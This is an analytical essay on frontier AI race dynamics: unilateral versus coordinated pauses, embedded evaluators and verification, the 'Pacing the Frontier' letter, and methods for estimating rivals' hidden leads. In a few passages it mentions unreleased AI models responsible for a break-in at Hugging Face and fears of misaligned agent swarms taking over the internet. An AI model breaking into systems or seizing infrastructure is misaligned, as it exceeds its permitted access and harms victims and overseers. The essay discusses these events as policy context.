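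Much of the pressure comes from the labour market. Amodei says many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of a particular responsible practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. Once a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. He has sometimes seen customers and the media have a similar effect.

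In this account, rivals copy the leader because doing so helps them hire, whether or not they trust it, so the leader doesn't have to prove it is sincere. It also doesn't have to give up its position, though Amodei says Anthropic has at times sacrificed revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead. But this works best for practices that make a company more attractive to staff and customers. A long halt in capabilities work might make it less attractive, particularly if customers can buy a better model elsewhere. The incentive is also weaker for Chinese developers, which mostly don't compete with Anthropic for the same recruits.

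Mowshowitz objects that by building ever stronger models in order to lead on safety, Anthropic pushes others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. And since Amodei accepts that a company can have some influence without being in front, Mowshowitz sees less reason to race towards superintelligence at all. His smaller worry about the recruitment evidence is that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give other companies a false idea of how much the practice matters.

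### A rival that believes the pause

Even a pause that fully convinces a rival can backfire, because a rival that wants to win will see a good time to catch up. Reassurance changes a rival's beliefs about the leader but not its goals, so it helps with a frightened rival and may encourage an ambitious one. Jervis himself gave the example of the British, who tried to conciliate Hitler. Partly because of their views about what had caused the First World War, they were inclined to believe that he had only limited and legitimate grievances.

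Osgood's answer was to limit the possible loss from any one step. Jervis makes a similar point about splitting a large transaction into small ones, so that each side can check the other's behaviour before going on. Suppose a leader with a four-month lead stops for one month and says it will continue only if its rival slows down too. If the rival keeps its present pace, the lead falls to three months, and if the rival speeds up by 50%, it falls to two and a half. The leader can then resume, having lost far less of its lead than it would have by stopping indefinitely.

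A pause that is easy to reverse can be less persuasive to rivals, however. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, recommend steps that require a real sacrifice and are hard to reverse if the aim is to get the other side to reciprocate. They note that some American officials dismissed the Soviet nuclear test halt of 1985 because Moscow seemed to have finished its tests already. A month-long pause in AI development avoids part of this conflict, because the leader can resume work the next day but can't recover the lost time. The pause must actually delay the leader's progress, though. A company that announces one just after finishing a big training run, or while its internal models continue to improve their successors, gives up little, so the pause is weak evidence that it is willing to slow down.

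Bidgood and Revill also think a rival is more likely to reciprocate if both sides are at similar stages of development. A country that is seven months behind may see a joint freeze as a way to keep it behind. Plan A tries to deal with this by letting other companies catch up, but the leader would then have to give up the advantage that made an early pause feasible.

Announcing the pause publicly adds a further risk. In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2026) modelled two groups that meet repeatedly over generations and can send reassurances that require some sacrifice from the sender. Private reassurances make new conflicts less likely. If some leak, they can lock in peace when they succeed or distrust when they fail. If China visibly exploited an American pause, later American leaders would find it harder to try another. Bidgood and Revill suggest talking privately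 to the other side before an announcement, so that the other side is less likely to dismiss the step as propaganda. This conflicts with Osgood's rule that the opponent should be unable to predict a step's subject, place or timing before it is announced.

A conditional pause also requires the leader to find out whether its rival has slowed down. With deployment lags of six weeks or more, a one-month pause could end before outsiders saw any sign of what the rival had done during it. Osgood advised continuing for a considerable time without a response from the rival, but a leader that is only a few months ahead could lose its lead after a few such pauses.

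## The case for disclosing progress first and slowing together

A leader that pauses first has to hope that its rivals believe it, and that it will find out in time whether they have slowed down too. Supporters of disclosure want to settle both questions before anyone pauses. They think that most developers would slow down if the others did, but that developers lack a way of knowing whether the others have. So they want developers to allow inspection first and agree on limits afterwards.

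The heads of two frontier developers came close to saying this at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

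Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote both men and model their problem. Two companies keep improving a technology, and each advance raises the risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. Once the risk is high enough, they are in a stag hunt, where each wants to stop only if the other does. If each can immediately see the other stop, both stop, because the first to do so knows the other will see it and follow. They may not stop if that news is delayed.

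The stag hunt from the case for racing shows roughly how much inspection could help. With a 40% risk of disaster, a developer should hold back only if it is at least 75% sure that the other will, and a pause that was easy to fake left it only 55% sure. Suppose an inspector catches 80% of secret training runs and never raises a false alarm. Of 100 developers that announce a pause, the 55 sincere ones all pass inspection, but so do 9 of the 45 cheats. Since 55 of the 64 that pass are sincere, a clean report raises the other side's confidence to 86%. Even an inspector who caught only 60% of cheats would raise it just past the 75% threshold.

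### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of the main American AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world had no tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development as a whole. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

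The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of slowing down later with a third party's support, not a pause (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

By the next day 1,224 people had signed, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. In an early count, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The only notable absence was Musk's company. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

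People who signed the same letter had quite different slowdowns in mind. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said he and most of the signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress "much faster than even today's rate", as Mowshowitz reports in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

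The letter doesn't set an order for these steps, but Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed it, wanted to start with more transparency within the United States about frontier training, internal deployment, the pace of progress, and risks and safeguards. He argued that the public and policymakers can't decide how fast AI should advance if they don't know how fast it is advancing. He added that transparency alone would not solve an international race, and that solving it would also require commitments that countries can verify.

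### Amodei's three steps

Amodei set out a fuller plan on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for having become more cautious. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. And he feared that within 6–12 months a swarm of agents as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. Amodei proposed three steps:

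1. **Embedded evaluators:** each frontier company gives outside assessors, such as the testing organisation METR, ongoing access like an employee's. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished models.
2. **Democratic coordination:** companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because it is legally difficult.
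3. **Global coordination:** the United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as these can be verified.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Amodei wrote that the steps need not come strictly in order, but he called the first the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

He expected the third step to be the hardest and divided it further. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists his possible agreements from easiest to hardest: banning a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; testing models before release; and setting a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. He compared the speed limit to Cold War caps on missiles, which limited the possible destruction but let each country keep its deterrent.

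Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour of the essay's publication, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Altman agreed that afternoon, and in the evening Hassabis said that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI, in a reply that Reece (2026) quotes in *Pacing the frontier*. Eight days before the essay, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws had asked for something similar in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), where they called coordinated pacing probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

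Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), and Trump refused one. But the White House later backed steps similar to embedded evaluators in an accord on superintelligence, and by November Anthropic had begun working with evaluators, Amodei wrote.

### What a promise to slow requires

"Disclosing progress" can mean at least five things, and a developer could reveal some of them without the others.

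| What a developer discloses | What a rival learns from it | Promises that depend on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| That a model exists | That there is something to catch up with | Any limit that covers internal models |
| How capable the model is | Roughly how long the lead is | Stopping at a set level of capability |
| How much computing power goes into research | How hard the developer is pushing | A cap on computing power for research |
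| How much AI speeds up that research | Whether the lead is likely to grow | A speed limit on self-improvement |
| That the developer is keeping to a halt | Whether it can safely stay halted itself | Any joint halt |

Rivals need only the last of these from each other for a complete halt. If both sides stop, the lead doesn't change, so two developers can stop together without knowing who is ahead.

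The leader does need to know that its lead is longer than the time a breach could go unnoticed. If a rival secretly resumed at its old pace for six weeks, a leader that started four months ahead would still be ahead when the breach was discovered, but one that started a month ahead would not. An inspector would also need a complete list of each developer's models, because a developer could otherwise halt one and keep training another. The inspector wouldn't have to show that list to anyone else.

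A promise to stop at a dangerous level of capability requires somebody to test whether a model has reached it, but rivals may only need to know the yes-or-no result. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, outlines an earlier scheme in which a developer that finds sufficiently dangerous abilities in a model pauses and notifies the others, who then pause too. The others learn that a developer has reached the dangerous level, but not how it got there.

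Amodei and Altman both say that by pacing they mean slowing down without stopping, which is harder to check than a complete halt because someone has to measure the speed of research. Computing power is one possible measure, but it can mislead. If a developer halves the computing power it spends on research while its AI agents triple what it gets out of each chip, its research goes one and a half times as fast as before. A speed limit would therefore also need figures for how much AI accelerates the work, and companies have no agreed way of producing them. ABC News reported that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has called for shared measures of progress towards self-improvement. A mild slowdown may therefore force developers to reveal more about their research than a halt would.

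### What disclosure could give away

One danger is that disclosure shows the race to be closer than the leader thought. In the worked example of a two-month halt, a leader that believes it is four months ahead, with a standard deviation of one month, should halt. If it then learns that its best estimate should have been a one-month lead, it should race. Supporters can answer that the example assumes the leader halts alone. If its rival halts too, a short lead is as safe as a long one, provided that inspectors catch breaches quickly enough. This is a good reason to disclose conduct before capability, but the two are hard to separate once the agreed limits depend on capability or speed.

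Disclosure can also give rivals technical clues. They learned that reasoning models worked from the release of o1, and they could learn that automated research was producing results from a published figure. Embedded evaluators are meant to reduce this risk by seeing the details and passing on only their conclusions. But the evaluators Amodei proposes would have offices, badges and company laptops, so an organisation that worked inside several companies would learn the secrets of all of them.

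### Who gains from pacing

If every company slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead. Amodei presents this as an advantage, since coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but a company that is behind may see it as a reason to refuse.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, their calls were "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He adds in his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that Amodei was not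 concerned enough to delay the share sale. Altman postponed OpenAI's share sale, saying the company had too much safety work to do.

Companies' lobbying is another reason for suspicion. According to Axios, New York assemblyman Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for mandatory outside audits. Other critics think the companies have asked for too little. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the July letter played down the danger, especially in its opening line that a better future was "not guaranteed".

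Supporters can reply that motives matter less when outsiders can check what a company does. They can also point to commitments that don't depend on new laws. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whether or not others did, and Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. This only partly meets Sacks' challenge, because a company can admit evaluators without slowing down. Anthropic later delayed a training run by six weeks, which comes closer to meeting it.

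Karpf's objection to the evaluators themselves is harder to answer. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator without that backing could reveal that a company had broken its promise but couldn't prevent it from doing so. This would still help a rival decide whether to keep its own side of the deal. Amodei also wants governments to require evaluators at every frontier company.

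### The rival outside the agreement

The companies most willing to disclose are American, but the rival American politicians fear most is China, where Berkowitz found no sign of a similar change in attitude. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. His second step therefore depends on an estimate of Chinese progress, which Chinese developers have not agreed to disclose. The Toda Peace Institute raised a related objection to one of his earlier essays, arguing that a single coalition of democracies can't govern risks on this scale. It proposed a United Nations process on verification.

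The policy analyst Samuel Hammond suggests starting with an American industry consortium that has narrow exemptions from antitrust law. It would share safety practices, pay for independent verification, monitor internal deployment and enforce coordinated delays. Hammond would turn to China after the companies have solved their collective action problem at home.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States has time for this. He argues that its real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a research lead of a few months. As AI does more of the research, the number of researchers and experiments a country can run depends increasingly on its computing power, so a country with far more of it could regain lost ground. Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its computing power and the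 United States didn't. If four American companies split the American total equally, each would have little more than twice as much as a single Chinese project.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued in August that companies need not wait for each other before stopping. He said the situation was dangerous enough that it was rational for a company to stop alone, and that if one did, others could follow more easily. He thought industry coordination and treaties would be better, but that they might take years, which would be too long. Mowshowitz didn't yet agree, but he was much less confident in his position than he had been two weeks earlier.

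## Estimating a rival's hidden models from public signals

Whether a company can stop alone without falling behind depends on its lead, which it has to estimate mostly from what its rivals have released. It can count the months between releasing a model and a rival releasing one about as good. This public gap isn't the same as the lead, because both companies had their models for some time before releasing them.

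Suppose the leader first had a model in January and released it in May, and the rival released its equal in August. The public gap is three months. If the rival's deployment lag was two months, it had its model by June, five months after the leader. If the lag was six months, it had the model by February, only one month after the leader. In general:

**lead = public gap + leader's deployment lag − rival's deployment lag**

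Suppose the leader's public models are three months ahead of its rival's. If the leader releases its models four months after building them, and the rival takes two to six months, the leader's actual lead is between one and five months. A two-month halt would be safe if the lead is five months but would put the leader behind if it is one. A government official who doesn't know the leader's lag either, and has to allow two to six months for both companies, can say only that the lead is between −1 and 7 months, where a negative lead means the rival is ahead.

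Released models also show a rival as it was some time ago. The formula compares the dates on which the two companies reached the level of the rival's newest public model, so its estimate of the lead is still right today only if they have advanced at the same pace since. Suppose the rival has just released that model and has been working 50% faster since it first had it, perhaps because the model helps with research. Over a two-month lag, it has gained an extra month of progress at the old pace, so the five-month lead is now four. Over a six-month lag, it has gained an extra three, so the one-month lead is now a two-month deficit. A leader that doesn't know the lag or whether the rival has sped up has to allow for a lead of anywhere from −2 to 5 months.

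If both companies had the same lag and kept the same pace, the lags would cancel and the public gap would equal the lead. But secrecy would still matter. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies whose internal progress becomes visible only after a fixed lag. A longer lag makes joint restraint harder to sustain, because a company that abandons restraint can get further ahead before its rival responds.

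The formula is also a reason to distrust trends in the public gap. If American companies held their models back three months longer and nothing else changed, the public gap to China would shrink by three months, and Chinese developers would seem to be catching up when they weren't. This may already be starting. OpenAI told Mills in November that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

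### Benchmark scores and release dates

A released model shows the minimum its developer was capable of when it finished the model. Rivals get this evidence only after the full lag between completion and deployment, and independent testing takes a little longer.

Epoch AI uses scores on its index to measure how many months the best Chinese model trails the best American one. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score and finds the last day on which the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. Since 2023, the gap has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

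Epoch AI estimates that between January and late May 2026, open-weight models, which include nearly all the leading Chinese ones, were four months behind closed models on average. This estimate favors the open models, because Epoch AI recalculated the scores from many random resamples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. When it required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. Epoch AI thinks its figures may understate the true gap, partly because open models tend to do worse on private tests and partly because the leading closed developers don't always release their best models.

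The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) runs its own tests and keeps some unpublished, which makes it harder for developers to train for them. CAISI assigns each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of answering correctly is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It fits θ and δ to all the results, then looks for the earlier American model with about the same ability. On this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026, was about eight months behind the frontier.

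A rival's estimated lag also depends on which skill the tests measure. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Zhipu's June 2026 model matched December 2025's GPT-5.2 overall and February 2026's Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking. That puts it six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking.

Some widely quoted figures give the gap as a percentage rather than in months. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between Chinese and American models at a record-low 6% in July 2026, down from 10–15% over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. By October it was around 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). A percentage gap shrinks as both sides approach full marks, even if the leader is still pulling away on harder problems. In CAISI's tests, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored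 96% on one set of school mathematics problems and GPT-5.5 scored 99%. On an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%.

Tests also become less precise at the frontier. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The top of that interval is more than six times the bottom. If time horizons doubled every four months, the interval would span about 11 months of progress, longer than most estimates of the American lead over China.

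### Current estimates

Most recent estimates put the best Chinese models three to nine months behind the best American ones. Chan testified to a House committee in April 2026 that they lagged by several months or more. In September, a Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to as much as nine months.

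Amodei gave a wider range that month, saying that the leading American companies are usually a few months apart at most and that their lead over Chinese developers is no more than 6–12 months in most cases (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He knows what Anthropic has in-house, but he has to guess about everyone else. He was also arguing that Anthropic's six-week delay was a substantial sacrifice, and the sacrifice looks larger if leads are short.

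| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Best Chinese and American models on many benchmarks | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Best open and closed models on many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
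| Mozilla, September 2026 | Chinese open-weight and American models | 4 months |
| Amodei, November 2026 | American and Chinese models | Rarely more than 6–12 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed models | 93 days |

The table doesn't show a clear trend, because the estimates use different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

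tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, object that a country thinking of slowing down needs to know what the gap would become if it did. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own computing power, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models. An American slowdown would mainly hold back the derived part. Benchmark scores measure the two together, so a Chinese model six months behind could belong to a developer that would soon stall without American models to learn from, or to one that could carry on alone.

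### Data centres, chips and money

A data centre's electricity supply limits how many chips can run there, and outsiders can often estimate it from planning documents or from satellite images of substations and cooling equipment. If a site draws 200 megawatts and each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, needs 2 kilowatts, the site can run at most 100,000 chips. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, three months of training comes to about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders can get this evidence early, because a large building is visible months before the chips inside it have trained anything.

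But a limit on computing power is a poor guide to how good the resulting model will be. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 in 2025, more than seven times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-5. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored higher on the index. Satellite images also can't show whether the chips in a building are training a new model or serving customers, and a developer can rent computing power in someone else's building.

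Chip purchases limit what a developer can train over the following year or so. Suppliers' sales figures give outsiders some idea of these purchases, usually a few months late. The figures are less reliable for China because they leave out smuggled chips and may count chips that Chinese companies rent abroad as another country's.

Financial filings give firmer numbers but arrive later still. Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Anthropic has since gone public too, so both must now publish accounts. A filing can show how much a company spent on computing power last quarter or last year, but often not how much of it went into research. Spending is also an unreliable guide to the size of a lead. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as Zhipu and its Chinese rival MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026),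 yet in summer 2026 CAISI placed Zhipu's GLM-5.2 six months behind, not several years. A developer with a smaller budget can stay closer to its rivals by learning from their models.

### Glimpses of unreleased models

Developers sometimes publish results from models they haven't released. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most famous example, and Mills reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to generate solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems. Like a release, such a result shows the least that the developer can do. It can arrive much sooner than a release because, although a proof takes time to write up and check, the company doesn't have to prepare a product.

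These results can mislead because the developer chooses which ones to publish. A model that proves one famous theorem may have failed at many others, and success in mathematics doesn't show how well it can run a research project. A lack of published results is even weaker evidence, since a developer may have a strong model and not want to advertise it.

A company can't easily choose what an accident reveals about its hidden models. Unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, so rivals learned something about OpenAI's internal models that the company hadn't planned to show them. But an accident reveals only the abilities that caused it.

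Statements by staff can be more up to date than any of this, because employees use the models every day, but they rarely contain measurements. Mills' sources called the unreleased models "far more powerful" and said that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers. That can't be put into the formula, because it could mean three months of progress or a year. Many of the sources also feared that their employers would put profit before safety, which gave them a reason to stress how powerful the models were. Still, the companies' replies to Mills were about safety and did not deny that the models existed. Rumours and people who change jobs spread similar news between companies.

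Brinton estimates an average gap of about 5 points between Anthropic's internal and public models. Epoch AI found that open models were 8 points behind closed ones in early 2026, or four to six months. At that rate, a 5-point gap would equal about two and a half to four months. This conversion is crude, and the data behind it end before Mills' report in late November.

### Why developers hold back or exaggerate

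All these signals come through companies that gain from being misjudged. A leader may keep a model private so that rivals can't distil it or see which methods worked, or to avoid spurring rivals to catch up or attracting regulators' attention. It could even hold back a stronger model until a rival matches its current public one. The public gap would then stay small however long the real lead was.

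A developer that is behind has more reason to exaggerate its progress, since it needs customers, recruits and investors to believe that it is close behind. It can usually do this without lying, by choosing benchmarks on which its model does well or by training the model hard for the public ones. Leaders exaggerate too, especially when they are raising money or want a rival to give up.

Published scores probably make developers that are behind look closer to the leader than they are, and secrecy hides how far the leader has got. Both errors make the lead look smaller than it is. But if a rival has the stronger hidden model, secrecy makes the leader's position look better than it is, so an outsider shouldn't correct every estimate in the same direction.

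### How far off past estimates were

Independent testers have checked several developers' claims about released models. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro appeared about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. By CAISI's estimate of eight months, those benchmarks understated the gap by about six months. CAISI belongs to a rival government, so its result also deserves some scrutiny. But it chose its tests before seeing any results, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.

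Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, which would have put it at most two months behind Anthropic's newest public model when GLM-5.2 was released. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight coding model, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own unpublished programming test.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. On the company's own list of 35 benchmarks, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). But in a simulated attack on a company's network, described in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Both sets of results can be right, because the government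 testers looked only at hacking. They warned that their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability was less certain than for other models because it rested on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

Neutral estimates can also shift by months, even when the models haven't changed. In Epoch AI's data from the end of 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 and OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8, so no Chinese model had caught up with o3. In the data Epoch AI published in May 2026, after adding more test results, the same two models scored 146.5 and 147.3. By the one-point rule they now count as equal, which would shorten the December 2025 gap by roughly two to four months.

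The estimated gap also depends on which date is used for a model. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Epoch AI counts from the release, which put Chinese models about eight and a half months behind at the end of 2025. Counting from the announcement would put them a little over 12 months behind, although the model OpenAI released may not have been quite the one it announced.

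Outsiders could make these checks because all the models eventually came out. If a model stays internal permanently, as Anthropic planned for Model 2, outsiders have no release date or public score to test their earlier guesses against.

The public gap to China is taken here as four to nine months, and the lags on both sides as anywhere from six weeks, as with Mythos Preview, to six months, as with GPT-4. The formula then puts the American lead between −0.5 and 13.5 months. The United States is therefore very probably ahead, but nobody can tell from public signals whether it would still be ahead after a three-month halt. For two American companies whose public models are at most three months apart, the same lags give a range of −4.5 to 7.5 months, so an outsider can't be sure which is ahead.

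## How AI companies and states learn about each other's work

Companies and governments also learn about their rivals from non-public sources, and even one good fact can narrow an estimate a lot. Based on public signals, the American lead over China could be anywhere from −0.5 to 13.5 months, mostly because outsiders don't know how long each side holds its models back before release. If American officials learned that the leading American company holds its models back for three months and its Chinese rival for two, the range would shrink to 5 to 10 months.

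The main channels differ in what they reveal and how far a rival can manipulate them. These are rough judgements:

| Channel | What it can reveal | Age of the information | Reliability | Could the rival plant it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff who change employer | Methods, failed experiments, plans | Current on the day they leave | Good on their own projects | Hardly, without misleading its own staff |
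| Shared investors | Spending, revenue, planned models | Weeks to months | Better on money than on capability | Yes, by exaggerating to raise money |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | Computing power ordered and used | Days for use; orders look a year ahead | Good on amounts, poor on purpose | Only by paying for chips it doesn't need |
| Customers with early access | What an unreleased model can do | Weeks before release | Good on the tasks they try | Only by supplying a weaker version |
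| Leaks and rumours | That a breakthrough may exist | Days | Poor | Easily |
| Querying a rival's model | What a released model can do | As old as the model | Good | Not without spoiling its product |
| Court cases | Plans, hiring, alleged weaknesses | Months to years | One-sided until a court tests it | Yes, but lying to a court is risky |
| Theft | Code, plans, the model itself | Current when stolen | Good if genuine | Yes, with decoys |
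| State intelligence | Any of the above | Varies | Hard for outsiders to judge | Yes, through double agents |

### People who change jobs

An engineer who joins a competitor knows which methods worked, which experiments failed and what the old employer planned to do next. The failures may be the most useful to learn about, because companies rarely publish them. But this knowledge starts to go out of date as soon as the engineer leaves, and the engineer may not know about the old employer's strongest model if only a small group could use it.

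Employees may not pass on trade secrets, but courts have let companies ask a lot. Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of poaching staff to obtain source code and other secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that she wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI.

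xAI then narrowed its complaint to a presentation that one of its former senior engineers had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. It said OpenAI wanted to know about Grok 4, released in July 2025, because OpenAI was "lagging" in reinforcement learning and its next ChatGPT update "could not compete" on complex reasoning. Lin dismissed the case for good in June, as Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. She said that asking candidates about their past work was routine, and that nothing showed OpenAI had pushed the engineer to reveal anything confidential. OpenAI said that he never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets.

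The complaint also shows that outsiders may learn little from a lawsuit about who is ahead. xAI had a strong incentive to describe OpenAI as desperate. If the update xAI meant was GPT-5, OpenAI overtook Grok 4 soon afterwards. The final ruling came 11 months after Grok 4's release, and by then it hardly mattered which company had been ahead in July 2025.

A lawsuit that isn't dismissed early can force a company to hand over internal documents, but judges don't let companies sue just to look for them. When xAI asked for six months to investigate after the first dismissal, Judge Lin refused and said the company should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). Even with the documents, xAI would have struggled to show that OpenAI had used a stolen method inside a model. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade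 Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, calls this one of the hardest problems in such cases.

A second dispute is about devices, not frontier models. Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees in July 2026, alleging that OpenAI was using its trade secrets to develop consumer hardware. In August it said that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. OpenAI countersued on 27 November. It said that Apple had rehired a man who spent six months at OpenAI and saw its plans for future hardware, and that he may have joined OpenAI to steal documents. Both companies deny the accusations against them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, 400 people had moved to it from Apple. If frontier developers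 exchange even a fraction as many people, each probably has a fair idea of what the others were working on a few months ago.

### Suppliers, investors and early customers

Some companies supply or own part of a developer and also compete with it. Google has invested in Anthropic and sells it computing power, while its own researchers build Gemini. A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer is using and how soon it wants more. This helps the provider tell whether the customer has started a big training run, but not whether the run is going well. Contracts normally limit who inside the provider may see this information, but outsiders can't check how well those limits work.

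Suppliers sometimes notice activity that an AI developer's rivals would want to know about. In 2024 Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's models, according to Just Security. This was before DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made it famous.

Early customers can learn about a hidden model's abilities directly. When Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, it let 11 organisations use it to find weaknesses in their software. They included Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia, according to index.vn. So at least one direct competitor, Google, could try the model. But the access was meant for defending software, and Google's security staff may not have been free to tell the Gemini team what they saw.

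### A rumour about Navier–Stokes

Rumours are the least reliable of these channels, but in September 2026 one set off a large research effort at OpenAI within a day.

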